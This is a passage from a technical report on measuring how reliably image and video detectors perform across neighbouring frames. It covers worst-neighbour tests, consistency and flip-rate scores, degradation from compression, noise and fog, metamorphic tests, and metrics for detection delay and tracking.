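- **Mismatched labels.** ImageNet's 1,000 classes are finer than the 30 in ImageNet VID, so the researchers had to map one list to the other. A ResNet-50 trained directly on the 30 classes still fell from 61.0% to 44.9%.
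- **Compression.** Leaving out the frames that a video file stores as changes from earlier ones reduced the drop from 14.6 points to 10.2, which Shankar and colleagues consider modest. But it also left only 415 anchors and probably fewer neighbours for each, and fewer neighbours mean fewer chances to fail. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of compression from the effect of a smaller group.

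The last result leaves more doubt for military footage than for web video, since drone links often compress much harder.

### Detectors lose both labels and boxes

For detectors, Shankar and colleagues replaced each anchor frame with the neighbour on which the detector had the lowest average precision, then calculated mAP as usual. They could do this only for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, because YouTube-BoundingBoxes has boxes for just one frame per second. They repeated the test for localisation alone, where a box counts as correct if it fits an object, whatever its label.

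| Detector | Task | mAP, anchor | mAP, worst neighbour | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | label and box | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | box only | 76.6 | 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | label and box | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | box only | 77.8 | 66.3 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | label and box | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | box only | 80.9 | 70.3 | 10.6 |

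The box-only scores, which ignore labels, fell nearly as far as the full scores for Faster R-CNN and about two-thirds as far for R-FCN, so the detectors were failing to locate objects as well as mislabelling them. In one published example, a detector labels a fox correctly in the anchor frame but labels it as a sheep in a nearby frame. In two others, of an airplane and a motorcycle, both the box and the label go wrong.

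The box-only score combines missing, badly placed and false boxes, so it does not measure how often the detector misses objects. To measure that, a tester has to follow individual objects from frame to frame.

### Consistency from one frame to the next

Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, compared detections in neighbouring frames of videos from the Multiple Object Tracking (MOT) Challenge. The videos are mostly street scenes in which each person keeps the same identity number throughout. In one pair of frames taken 0.03 seconds apart, the detector Mask R-CNN found three of the four people in each frame, missing a woman in the first and a man in the second. Its accuracy was the same in both frames, but its output changed for two of the four people.

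To measure this, Tung and colleagues take each pair of consecutive frames, i and j, and consider only the objects present in both:

consistency = ( shared objects − found in i but missed in j − missed in i but found in j ) / shared objects

In their example, the first frame contains objects A, B and C, and the second contains A, B and D, so only A and B are in both. The detector finds A in both frames but B only in the first, so the consistency is (2 − 1 − 0) / 2 = 0.5. The score for a video is the average over all pairs of consecutive frames.

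Tung and colleagues ran four detectors on 11 videos with a confidence threshold of 0.7. Consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them, were both more consistent and more accurate than RetinaNet and SSD, which locate and classify objects in one pass.

The score applies to every step between frames, so even at 97.1%, an object in view for ten seconds at 30 frames per second would switch between found and missed about nine times. At 83.2%, it would switch about 50 times. Detector A, which misses objects independently, would score about 90.5%, inside the measured range. This doesn't show that real detectors also miss independently, because many patterns of misses can produce the same number of switches.

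A detector that finds nothing has a consistency of 100%, so consistency is only meaningful alongside accuracy. Tung and colleagues argue that consistent errors still have one advantage, because engineers can investigate a detector that always misses the same 5% of objects more easily than one that misses different objects in each frame. This is true in a laboratory with ground truth, but in use a detector with consistent errors has the same drawback as Detector B.

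They also tried to improve consistency without retraining the detectors, by correcting the images before detection. Compressing each frame in the lossy WebP format and then sharpening its edges was the best combination. It raised consistency by 5.1 points for Faster R-CNN, 3.2 for RetinaNet, 3.0 for Mask R-CNN and 1.3 for SSD, and it raised accuracy for all four. Most of the gain came from sharpening, which alone added 3.6 points for Faster R-CNN, compared with 0.6 for compression alone. Brightening the images made three of the detectors slightly more consistent but slightly less accurate.

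Oddly, mirroring the images in the same experiment lowered accuracy by 19 to 28 points, even though a mirrored street scene looks natural. This drop is unexplained, so it would be sensible to repeat the sharpening test on one's own footage before relying on its result.

More recent papers have adapted the idea. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) applies it to the labels a system gives to traffic signs filmed from a vehicle. Its flip rate is the share of pairs of consecutive observations of a sign in which the label changes, averaged over tracks with at least five observations. The paper warns that a system that always gives the same wrong label scores perfectly.

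*PTC-IoU* (2026) needs no ground truth. It pairs overlapping boxes of the same class in adjacent frames, then divides the confidence that the two frames share by the total confidence across both, counting the shared part once. The score falls when a box appears in only one frame or when a box's confidence changes between frames. An operator could calculate it live on unlabelled footage, as a warning that the detector has become unsteady. An object missed in both frames would not affect the score.

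### Larger models on the same test sets

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on datasets including both of the reviewed test sets. They fitted a trend through the standard models to predict accuracy on the worst neighbours from accuracy on the anchors, then looked for models that beat it. Most robustness techniques made no difference.

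Models trained to resist adversarial examples scored above the trend, by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But that training also made them less accurate overall. On the worst neighbours in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Among the models trained on extra data, only EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million additional images, was both highly accurate and substantially above the trend, by 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

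More data and larger networks helped less on YouTube frames than on other test sets. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) trained a large ResNet on up to 13 million images instead of one million, and for ten times as many steps. This typically removed 20 to 30% of its errors on a range of test sets, but the improvement was smallest on the YouTube frames, whether they scored the anchor frame or the worst neighbour. Replacing a small network with a large one also helped least on those frames.

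The best published worst-neighbour scores belong to CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, with no further training. The 2021 version of *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* gives these results for its largest variant:

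| Test set | Anchor frame | Worst neighbour | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.3% | 89.2% | 6.1 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.2% | 88.5% | 6.7 |

Shankar and colleagues call CLIP significantly more robust than any other model they tested. It certainly makes fewer errors, but it is less clear whether it is more stable across frames than other models would be at the same accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, error rates roughly double between the anchor frame and the worst neighbouring frame for both CLIP (4.7% to 10.8%) and ResNet-152 (15.2% to 29.8%). CLIP's smaller drop in accuracy may mostly reflect its low error rate on the anchor frames. On artificially altered image sequences, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP less stable than standard classifiers.

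CLIP's score also does not carry over to adapted versions of the model. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), retraining only the last layer on ImageNet photographs cut accuracy on the anchor frames from 95.9% to 86.5% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and from 95.8% to 66.5% on YTBB-Robust. Part of the drop on YTBB-Robust may come from labels, since Taori and colleagues note that the YouTube classes correspond poorly to ImageNet's. Averaging the original and retrained weights equally raised accuracy to 95.5% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 89.7% on YTBB-Robust. These figures cover only anchor frames, so they don't show how consistent the adapted models were across neighbouring frames.

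Nobody appears to have published worst-neighbour scores on either test set for any model newer than the 2021 CLIP. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) notes that the influential robustness benchmarks for large multimodal models still concentrate on static images, although some work on video has begun. Current models are far more capable than CLIP, and their predictions may well flicker less from frame to frame, but a buyer would have to measure the difference.

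### Does the worst frame matter?

Under pm-k, a model that gets one frame in twenty wrong fails the whole group, even though a person watching the video might not notice an error that lasts a thirtieth of a second. One could therefore object that pm-k overstates the seriousness of harmless flicker.

If we score the two detectors from the earlier example in the same way, Detector A finds an object in all 20 neighbours only 36% of the time, and Detector B does so 95% of the time. Yet a 3-of-5 rule corrects almost all of Detector A's misses, while Detector B never reports five of the objects. Anyone choosing by pm-k alone would therefore pick Detector B, the wrong one. The score also falls automatically as k grows, because each extra neighbour is another chance to fail.

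The test adds to the drop in accuracy by using whichever neighbouring frame is worst for each model. Shankar and colleagues addressed this by testing every model on the same neighbour of each anchor, the one that the most models got wrong. The drop was smaller but still substantial. This only partly solves the problem, because they chose those frames for their difficulty too.

With recorded footage, software can smooth the output using frames from before and after an error. Shankar and colleagues' main reply is that smoothing works much less well on live video, because later frames do not exist yet and waiting for them causes a delay. They cite a fatal collision involving an automated test vehicle in which flickering classifications reportedly mattered. The paper does not test smoothing, so it does not show how much of the drop a live filter would remove. Brief errors can also cause larger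 errors in later processing, as with the tracker described earlier that drops an object at the first miss.

Training a model on its worst neighbours has not solved the problem. When Shankar and colleagues tried this with ResNet-50, the drop in accuracy from anchors to worst neighbours shrank from 15.1 points to 6.4, but accuracy fell from 80.8% to 36.2% on the anchors and from 65.7% to 29.8% on the worst neighbours. A supplier could present this as an improvement by quoting only the drop, so a tester should ask for both accuracies.

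How much the worst frame matters depends on what the system does with it. If a single frame can trigger an alarm, or if an analyst receives still images cut from the video, pm-k measures a real risk. If a tracker smooths the output first, the length of each error matters more. *Following the Flow* (2026) offers a more suitable score for that case, which divides each object's longest run of consecutive misses by its time in view. The paper applied the score to small objects filmed with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Detector A's longest gap would usually be one or two frames out of 300, a score below 0.01. Each of the five objects that Detector B never finds would score 1.

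## Experiments on deliberately altered footage

When a detector finds a car in one frame of ordinary video and misses it in the next, several things have usually changed at once, such as the car's position, the light on it and the compression. A tester can alter the footage to change one of these and keep the rest fixed. Most alterations leave every object where it was, so the ground truth for the original clip also works for the altered one.

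### The procedure

The tester chooses a clip, applies one change (such as blur) at several strengths from barely visible to severe, and runs the model on every version with the same confidence threshold. The tester then compares the results object by object with those for the original clip. Suppose a clip contains 1,000 object appearances, of which the model gets 900 right. Blurring might give these results:

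| Result on the original | Correct when blurred | Omitted when blurred | Mislabelled when blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (900) | 790 | 80 | 30 |
| Omitted (70) | 8 | 60 | 2 |
| Mislabelled (30) | 7 | 3 | 20 |

Frame recall falls from 90% to 80.5%, a net loss of 95 appearances. The blur caused 110 new errors, but the model also got 15 appearances right that it had got wrong before. The new errors are 80 omissions and 30 misclassifications. They need separate counts because an analyst can check a wrong label on the screen but may never look at an object that the model leaves out.

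Saving an altered clip usually compresses it again, so the unaltered clip should go through the same step. Otherwise the test measures the effects of the alteration and the extra compression together.

The results also depend on whether the alteration varies from frame to frame. If the software draws new random noise for every frame, the resulting misses may be brief enough for a 3-of-5 rule to repair. Dirt on a lens, however, covers the same part of the picture throughout. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* notes that tests typically alter each frame separately and ignore the links between frames.

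When frames are dropped, a detector that treats each frame separately gives the same results on the remaining frames, so the damage appears in the tracker. If a car 12 pixels long moves 6 pixels per frame, its boxes in consecutive frames have an IoU of 0.33. If every second frame is missing, the car moves 12 pixels between the remaining frames and its boxes no longer overlap, so the tracker depends entirely on its prediction of the car's movement.

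Hiett, Boyd and colleagues (2022), a British team, applied this kind of test to a system for FMV. *Meaningful machine learning robustness evaluation in real-world machine learning enabled system contexts* describes a perturbation engine that alters the data, a test pipeline, and a stage that produces the metrics. The team wanted to know, for example, whether performance would hold when the same scene appeared in different light. The study was a proof of concept on a small set of images, and the paper does not discuss the FMV system. The method is useful, but the study provides little evidence of how often such systems fail.

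Testing at several strengths matters because the pattern of accuracy loss depends on the type of degradation. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Based Deep Learning Models* (Seals, 2019) tested Faster R-CNN on still photographs with nine kinds of degradation at 12 strengths each. Blur, noise and shrinking reduced accuracy steeply at first and then more slowly. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on accuracy within a middle range but reduced it a lot outside that range. Changes in saturation and sharpness reduced accuracy slightly at almost any strength.

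Newer detectors also get worse as the damage increases. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that the performance of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR declined steadily on still images. In *VLOD-TTA* (2025), the mean average precision of YOLO-World, which can detect objects named in text, approached zero under the most severe noise and pixelation.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

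*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the five-step strength scale that many of these tests use. Its ImageNet-C dataset applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs at each strength. A second dataset, ImageNet-P, uses ten kinds of change to turn each photograph into short artificial videos of more than 30 frames. In one, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. In others, it gradually tilts, brightens or changes scale.

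The score is the probability that the classifier's label changes from one frame to the next:

flip probability = [1 / (m(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1( f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) )

Here m is the number of sequences, n is the number of frames in each, and f(xᵢ,ⱼ) is the label for frame j of sequence i. The term after the sums is 1 if the label differs from the previous frame's and 0 otherwise, and j runs from 2 to n. For the noise sequences, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean first frame, because the noise does not build up. The flip rate is the flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, on the same kind of change. The mean flip rate is the average over all ten kinds of change.

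ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences that changed scale, or between four and five label changes in a 31-frame sequence. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0%, and the larger ResNeXt-101 had one of 43.2%. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) later reported significant further improvement.

The flip rate requires no ground truth and, like the similar score for traffic signs, does not count errors that stay the same from frame to frame. It also gives a switch between two dog breeds the same weight as a switch from a dog to a car. A classifier always gives some label, so the test cannot reveal missed objects.

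A good result on heavily damaged pictures does not guarantee that a network's label will stay steady from frame to frame. VGG networks, an older family, did worse than ResNets on ImageNet-C but could be at least as stable on ImageNet-P.

### Noise and a commercial service

In *Are Industrial ML Image Classifiers Robust to Withstand Adversarial Attacks on Videos?*, Chuprov, Mahajan and colleagues tested Amazon Rekognition, a cloud service that labels objects in images and video. They chose 25 dashcam clips, each 8 to 10 seconds long, with clearly visible traffic lights and road signs. In each frame they turned 2, 5, 8, 10 or 15% of the pixels white. They present this as an attack, but they chose the pixels at random, so it is also a test of simple image noise.

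Rekognition returned results every half second. On the original clips, it reported traffic lights at 82.2% of the moments when it reported anything, and road signs at 61.4%. Both rates dropped quickly at 2% noise, then more gradually as noise increased. Chuprov and colleagues report 51.9% for traffic lights and 11.3% for road signs at one of the higher noise levels, but do not make clear which. Average confidence fell by about 10% at 2% noise, a level they describe as slightly perceptible to a person.

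These rates do not measure frame recall, because a traffic light may have left the view before the clip ended and because they exclude moments when the service reported nothing at all. The noisy clips had also been compressed an extra time with different settings, and their files were much larger. The fall in performance is large enough to take seriously, but the study does not establish how much of it comes from the noise alone.

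### Compression and bit rate

The best evidence on compression comes from surveillance footage. For *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) collected 50 videos from sources including fixed, dashboard and body-worn cameras. They labelled people, bikes and vehicles in 5,790 frames, then compressed each video at five levels with H.264, a widely used format. They ran a YOLOv5 detector trained to detect these three classes and scored it with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

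| Compression setting | Average bit rate (megabits per second) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (lightest) | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 47 (heaviest) | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Cutting the bit rate by up to 85% barely reduced average accuracy, but further cuts reduced it quickly. At the heaviest compression setting, results were still decent for some videos but poor for others, especially dark or unevenly lit scenes and those with fast-moving objects. The detector lost small objects first, and its accuracy fell more for bikes than for people or vehicles, possibly because compression destroys the bikes' thin frames. Retraining the detector on compressed images recovered at most 1% in F1.

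The bit rates themselves do not apply to aerial footage. When an aircraft moves, nearly the whole picture changes between frames, so the same bit rate preserves less detail than it would with a fixed camera. Detail also depends on the encoder's settings. *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024) compressed drone footage with a very fast preset, which saves time but compresses less efficiently. A realistic test would use the same encoder and settings as the actual video link.

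Enan, Calhoun and Chowdhury (2025) adjusted the compression of traffic video to protect vehicle detection. This reduced bandwidth use by a factor of up to 72 in places with very poor connections while preserving detection performance.

Video-language models lose accuracy under compression as well. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE-Bench*, asked 23 openly available models multiple-choice questions about clean and altered videos. For everyday scenes, the average losses in percentage points were:

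| Alteration | Loss, all questions | Loss, simplest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Partly obscured glass | 20.1 | 27.1 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| Low bit rate | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Underexposure | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Motion blur | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| Overexposure | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Errors in the video data | 4.4 | 4.9 |

Performance fell most on the simplest questions, which are about an obvious object or event and are closest to object recognition. Each alteration was tested at only one strength, so the order might change at other strengths.

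### Fog, thermal images and tracking

Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, added fog to images and videos of small drones in flight. Their formula mixes the clear picture J with the brightness of the fog, A:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Software estimates the distance d of each point on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the fog. At the farthest distance, d = 1, t is 0.67 for β = 0.4, 0.20 for β = 1.6 and 0.03 for β = 3.6. The contrast between two points at that distance is multiplied by t, so a distant drone almost vanishes against the sky in the densest fog.

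Recall fell much more than precision because the detectors mostly missed the drones and did not produce many more false alarms. Pouladi and colleagues then measured tracking with MOTA, which is 1 minus the number of misses, false alarms and identity changes per true appearance. On one video, a YOLO11s detector trained on clear images scored 0.995 with no added fog, 0.980 at β = 1.6 and only 0.140 at β = 3.6. A test that stopped at medium fog would not have shown this drop. The same detector trained on foggy images scored 0.960 in the densest fog.

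Removing the fog with software before detection gave mixed results. On another video, it lowered one detector's MOTA from 0 to −0.578. A score that low requires at least 58 false alarms for every 100 true appearances, whereas the detector had reported nothing before the fog was removed.

Surveillance systems may also combine colour and thermal cameras. *TriNetra* (2026) blurred or saturated the thermal image in each of 630 image pairs. When the system always gave the thermal image full weight, AP@50 averaged over classes fell from 66.7% to 29.2%. When it gave unreliable thermal images less weight, the score fell from 70.0% to 43.6%.

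Testers can also alter the detections that a tracker receives without changing the footage. *Beyond the Survey* (2026) did this with eight trackers and concluded that most designs assume nearly perfect detections.

### Tests that need no labels

Metamorphic testing checks a known relation between two outputs, so it does not require ground truth. For example, if a tester mirrors a clip, the model should find the same objects in mirrored positions. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, a car that spans pixels 100 to 220 from the left should span pixels 1,700 to 1,820 in the mirrored version. If the model reports the car in only one version, at least one output is wrong.

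*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) inserted an extra object into still images and checked that the detections of everything else stayed the same. The new object has to be placed carefully because it could cover something already in the image. *MarMot* (2023) uses the same kind of check to monitor self-driving software while it runs. If slightly brightening the camera image changes the output a lot, the network may be unreliable at that moment.

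A metamorphic relation has to hold for the system under test. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example that a recogniser should find the same objects whether a video plays forwards or backwards. A detector that processes each frame separately passes this test automatically. A tracker detects a car some time after it appears, and reversing the clip moves that delay to the other end of the car's appearance, so the tester should compare the lists of objects found rather than individual frames. Mirroring also has exceptions, because it reverses text and road signs.

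In Tung and colleagues' published test on mirrored street videos, detectors lost accuracy for unexplained reasons. The loss could reflect a real weakness in the detectors, but a tester who sees such a drop should first check that the ground truth boxes were mirrored along with the pictures. Like the flip rate, metamorphic tests miss consistent errors, so a model that fails to detect a truck in both the original and altered footage passes.

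### How people cope with degraded video

In 2010, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a comparable test of people, *Video Quality Tests for Object Recognition Applications*. In the test, 37 viewers with public safety experience watched short clips. Each clip contained one of seven objects, including a gun, a phone and a mug, either on a stand or in the hand of someone walking. The clips came in two resolutions, each at five bit rates.

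Viewers had to choose an object from a list and could not answer "unsure", so the scores were corrected for guessing using R − W/(n − 1), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers and n is the number of choices. With seven choices, 80 right answers out of 100 give a corrected score of about 77.

For large objects outdoors in daylight, viewers reached 90% recognition at 0.128 megabits per second. For small stationary objects, they needed 0.512 megabits per second, and for small moving objects they did not reliably reach 90% at any bit rate. In the dark with flashing lights, recognition levelled off at about 80% for stationary objects and 60% for carried ones, however high the bit rate. The lower resolution gave better results in poor light, which DHS could not explain.

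People and the YOLOv5 detector thus both had trouble with small size, darkness and movement. Their scores are not directly comparable, though, because the viewers knew that an object was present and only had to name it. The viewers' test could therefore measure misclassified objects but not missed ones.

Judging footage by whether it looks good enough to a person would also be risky. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) points out that existing automatic quality scores imitate human perception, and computer vision may need something different. Even so, O'Byrne and colleagues found that one such score, VMAF, tracked average detection performance fairly well, so it may serve as a rough warning of excessive compression.

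### Do artificial changes stand in for real ones?

How closely altered footage matches real footage depends on the alteration. Compressing a video with the real encoder reproduces the actual process, and a pixel shift is close to the effect of a moving camera. Weather is harder to imitate. The artificial snow created by He and colleagues has flakes in the air but none on the ground, and their artificial night relies on rough assumptions about where the lights are. Actual bad weather also changes what is in the scene, for example by making drivers switch on their headlights.

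A buyer who chooses between models based on simulated footage may pick the one that does worse on real footage. Gemma 4 31B beat Cosmos-Reason2 32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points on driving footage in each of simulated rain, snow, night and fog, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points on footage from the real conditions. The real and simulated sets used different scenes and questions, so the simulation may not be the only reason for the reversal. Gu and colleagues' correlations were high for small shifts but low for compression, which also suggests that some alterations predict performance on natural video much better than others.

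Real footage cannot show the same traffic at the same moment with and without rain, and it is scarce. The 149 real-world clips in *Robust Promptable Video Object Segmentation* (2026) contain 613 labelled objects and average only 22 frames each. Altered footage is therefore better for finding how strong an alteration must be before a particular system breaks down, while real footage is better for estimating how often the system will fail in use. Altering the picture or the detections cannot test a vehicle type or viewing angle that is missing from the original clips.

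Training a model on the alterations used in a test can make the test misleading. In experiments by He and colleagues, training Qwen3.5-9B on altered videos raised its accuracy on real bad-weather footage from 76.7% to 81.1%. With a higher learning rate, however, training for longer raised accuracy on altered videos from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered it on real footage from 77.8% to 75.0%. For a similar reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the alterations in their test. Testers should ask suppliers which alterations they used in training.

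## Scores from labelled video benchmarks

A labelled video benchmark is a set of clips with ground truth, on which testers can run many models and compare their scores. The ranking depends on which score they choose, because each one counts some errors and leaves others out. One short clip is enough to show the differences. A car is in view for ten frames, and a detector reports the following:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
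|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | none | none | none | car | car | car | truck | none | car | car |

The detector is right in five frames, so its frame recall is 0.5. It locates the car in six frames, counting the box labelled "truck". Object recall is 1 because the detector finds the only car, but it would be 0 if the test required a correct report for more than half of the car's time in view. The detection delay is three frames. The label switches twice, to "truck" in frame 7 and back to "car" in frame 9, and the track breaks once, in frame 8.

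### Delay before the first report

A detector can reduce its delay to zero by reporting objects everywhere, so a delay score needs a limit on false alarms. *CaTDet* (2018) set the confidence threshold so that every detector had the same precision, then averaged the delays. Mao and colleagues found a flaw in this method. In their example, an object is in view for four frames and precision must exceed 0.6. One detector needs a threshold of 0.75 to reach that precision, which gives a delay of two frames. If the same detector becomes more confident about the object in the fourth frame, a threshold of 0.35 is enough and the delay drops to zero, even though its confidence in the earlier frames hasn't changed.

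They therefore fix the number of false boxes per true object appearance. In the ten-frame clip, a ratio of 0.1 allows one false box, and the "truck" box already uses that up. At each ratio, the calculation is:

D̄ = (1/N) × Σ min(Dᵢ, 30)

p = 1 / (D̄ + 1)

Here Dᵢ is the delay for object i in frames, N is the number of objects, and p estimates the detector's chance of finding an object in any one frame. Average delay (AD) comes from the mean of p over six ratios between 0.1 and 3.2:

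AD = 1 / (mean of p) − 1

Suppose the detector in our example has a delay of three frames at the three strictest ratios and one frame at the other three. Then p is 0.25 at the three strictest ratios and 0.5 at the others, so the mean is 0.375 and AD is 1.67 frames. A plain average of the delays would be 2 frames. Mao and colleagues chose a formula that gives more weight to short delays because the difference between no delay and one frame matters more than the difference between 14 frames and 15.

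At a single threshold, this score easily separates the two detectors from the earlier example that both had 95% frame recall. Detector A, which misses at random, has a delay of about 0.05 frames. Detector B, which never finds five of its 100 objects, has a delay of 1.5 frames. But because the delay is capped at 30 frames, an object that is never found counts no more than one found after one second of video at 30 frames per second.

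Mao and colleagues checked the score by altering the output of an R-FCN detector:

| Change to the output | mAP | Delay at fixed precision | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| First five detections of each object suppressed | 0.63 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| Higher confidence from 20 frames after each object appears | 0.70 | 12.5 | 8.9 |

Suppressing the early detections hardly changed mean average precision (mAP) but increased average delay (AD) by nearly five frames. Boosting the late detections raised mAP by six points and left AD almost the same.

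Real detectors also rank differently by delay than by mAP. FGFA, which combines image features from several frames, had a higher mAP than R-FCN (0.675 against 0.642) but a longer delay (10.2 frames against 9.0). Its delay was 0.7 to 2.0 frames longer than R-FCN's in each of three separate parts of the test set. DFF saves computation by running its full network only on occasional key frames. With one key frame in ten, it had a higher mAP than a half-trained R-FCN (0.613 against 0.567) but a slightly longer delay (11.6 frames against 11.2).

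A buyer who looks only at mAP could miss differences in how quickly detectors find objects. Adding a smaller anchor box size to Faster R-CNN barely changed its mAP, from 0.563 to 0.562, but cut the delay for small objects from 13.5 frames to 11.3. Objects are often smallest when they first appear, so this change helps at the point when a warning system needs to detect them.

All these delays are in frames. A delay of three frames is a tenth of a second at 30 frames per second but 1.5 seconds on a wide-area camera that records two frames per second. A tester should therefore convert delays to seconds before comparing results from different footage.

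### Counting views of an object

Sobti and colleagues argue that a detector should find each distinct view of an object but need not find the object in every frame, because a tracker can fill the gaps. Their score, VmAP, groups an object's appearances into sets. The first box starts a set, and later boxes join it if they would overlap the first one after a shift of up to 10 pixels in each direction. A box that would not overlap starts a new set.

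A set counts as found if the detector is right in at least one of its frames. False boxes still count one by one. This gives a video recall and a video precision:

VR = sets found / all sets

VP = sets found / (sets found + false boxes)

VmAP is the average precision calculated from these two values, averaged over all classes.

If the car in our example is 12 pixels long and moves 6 pixels per frame, its ten appearances form three sets: frames 1 to 4, 5 to 8, and 9 to 10. The detector is right at least once in each set, so its video recall is 1. If the car moves 12 pixels per frame, its appearances form five sets of two frames. The detector finds nothing in frames 1 and 2 and reports nothing correct in frames 7 and 8, so its video recall is 0.6. Frame recall is 0.5 at both speeds.

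Sobti and colleagues do not discuss a side effect of this dependence on movement in aerial footage. When the camera pans, a parked car moves across the picture and forms many sets, while the same car filmed by a hovering drone forms one. The 10-pixel tolerance also covers a different distance on the ground at every zoom level.

VmAP penalizes false alarms much more heavily than mAP does. A parked car detected in 300 frames counts as one success, but a false car detected on a shed roof in 300 frames counts as 300 errors. Sobti and colleagues designed it this way because repeated false alarms can overwhelm a user. On the hamster clips in ImageNet VID, they compared the confidence threshold that gave the best frame-level scores with the one that gave the best scores on their own metric. For DFF, the second threshold cut false boxes from 108 to 1, while video recall fell only from 87.0% to 84.8%.

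Sobti and colleagues also compared FGFA with MEGA, another detector that combines frames, on the clip where FGFA missed a small boat. FGFA had the higher mAP, but its VmAP was 44.5 against 57.8 for MEGA. In another clip, CaTDet, which combines a detector with a tracker to save computation, had a lower mAP than R-FCN (23.8 against 61.2) but a higher VmAP (81.8 against 77.6). These results come from single clips that they picked as illustrations.

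They also showed that the choice of clips can change mAP. As they increased the frames of one small object from 60 to 360, DFF's mAP fell from 98.3 to 91.4, even though the detector and the two objects stayed the same. Its VmAP stayed between 53.5 and 55.2.

### Gaps and jitter

*On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* adds up three kinds of instability. One is the fragment error described earlier, averaged over all objects. The detector in our example switches between finding and missing the car three times in nine steps, so its fragment error is 0.33. The error is the same whether or not the "truck" box counts as finding the car.

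Centre-position error measures how much the boxes jitter. In each frame, the tester divides the horizontal distance between the centres of the detector's box and the true box by the true box's width, and the vertical distance by its height. The error is the standard deviation of the horizontal values plus that of the vertical values, averaged over objects. If the six boxes on our 12-pixel car are alternately 2 pixels too far left and 2 pixels too far right, the error is 2/12, or 0.17, but if all six are 2 pixels too far right, it is zero. The third component measures variation in the size and shape of the boxes in the same way.

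Jitter matters when software uses the boxes to estimate speed or distance. A driver-assistance system, for example, can work out the time to a collision from how fast a box grows, and an unsteady box makes that estimate unreliable.

The 2016 study compared accuracy with stability for two detectors on street and driving video, using eight processing methods for each. The correlation between accuracy and stability was fairly low, and no method was best at both. Smoothing the boxes with a simple tracker mostly improved stability, while copying detections into neighbouring frames mostly improved accuracy. Averaging overlapping boxes, instead of keeping only the highest-scoring one, improved both.

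Fragment error counts the breaks but not their length. *Following the Flow* measures length with the longest interruption score described earlier, which is 3/10, or 0.3, for our car because of the three frames at the start. It also reports the average length of the unbroken runs of detections. The car has two runs, of three and two frames, so the average is 2.5 frames, or 0.25 of its time in view.

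A related score suits a tracker that follows a single target that an operator has marked. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (2026) measures the share of the sequence before the tracker first loses the target. If an operator marked our car in frame 4, the tracker would hold it for four of the remaining seven frames and score 0.57. Frames after the first loss don't count, so a tracker gains nothing by finding the target again. This makes sense if the tracker steers the camera, since the target may leave the picture for good once the tracker loses it.

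### Tracking scores

Tracking benchmarks also test whether the system keeps the same track number on an object from frame to frame. MOTA, the score used in the fog experiments, is the oldest of the three common scores. It is 1 minus the total number of misses, false boxes and identity switches divided by the number of true appearances. An identity switch happens when a correctly placed box has a different track number from the previous correctly placed box on the same object.

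IDF1 pairs each object with at most one track. It counts the frames in which the paired track covers the object (IDTP), the object's other appearances (IDFN) and all other tracked boxes (IDFP):

IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + 0.5 × IDFN + 0.5 × IDFP)

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, argue that MOTA gives too much weight to detection and IDF1 too much to identity. Their score, HOTA, combines a detection score, DetA, and an association score, AssA:

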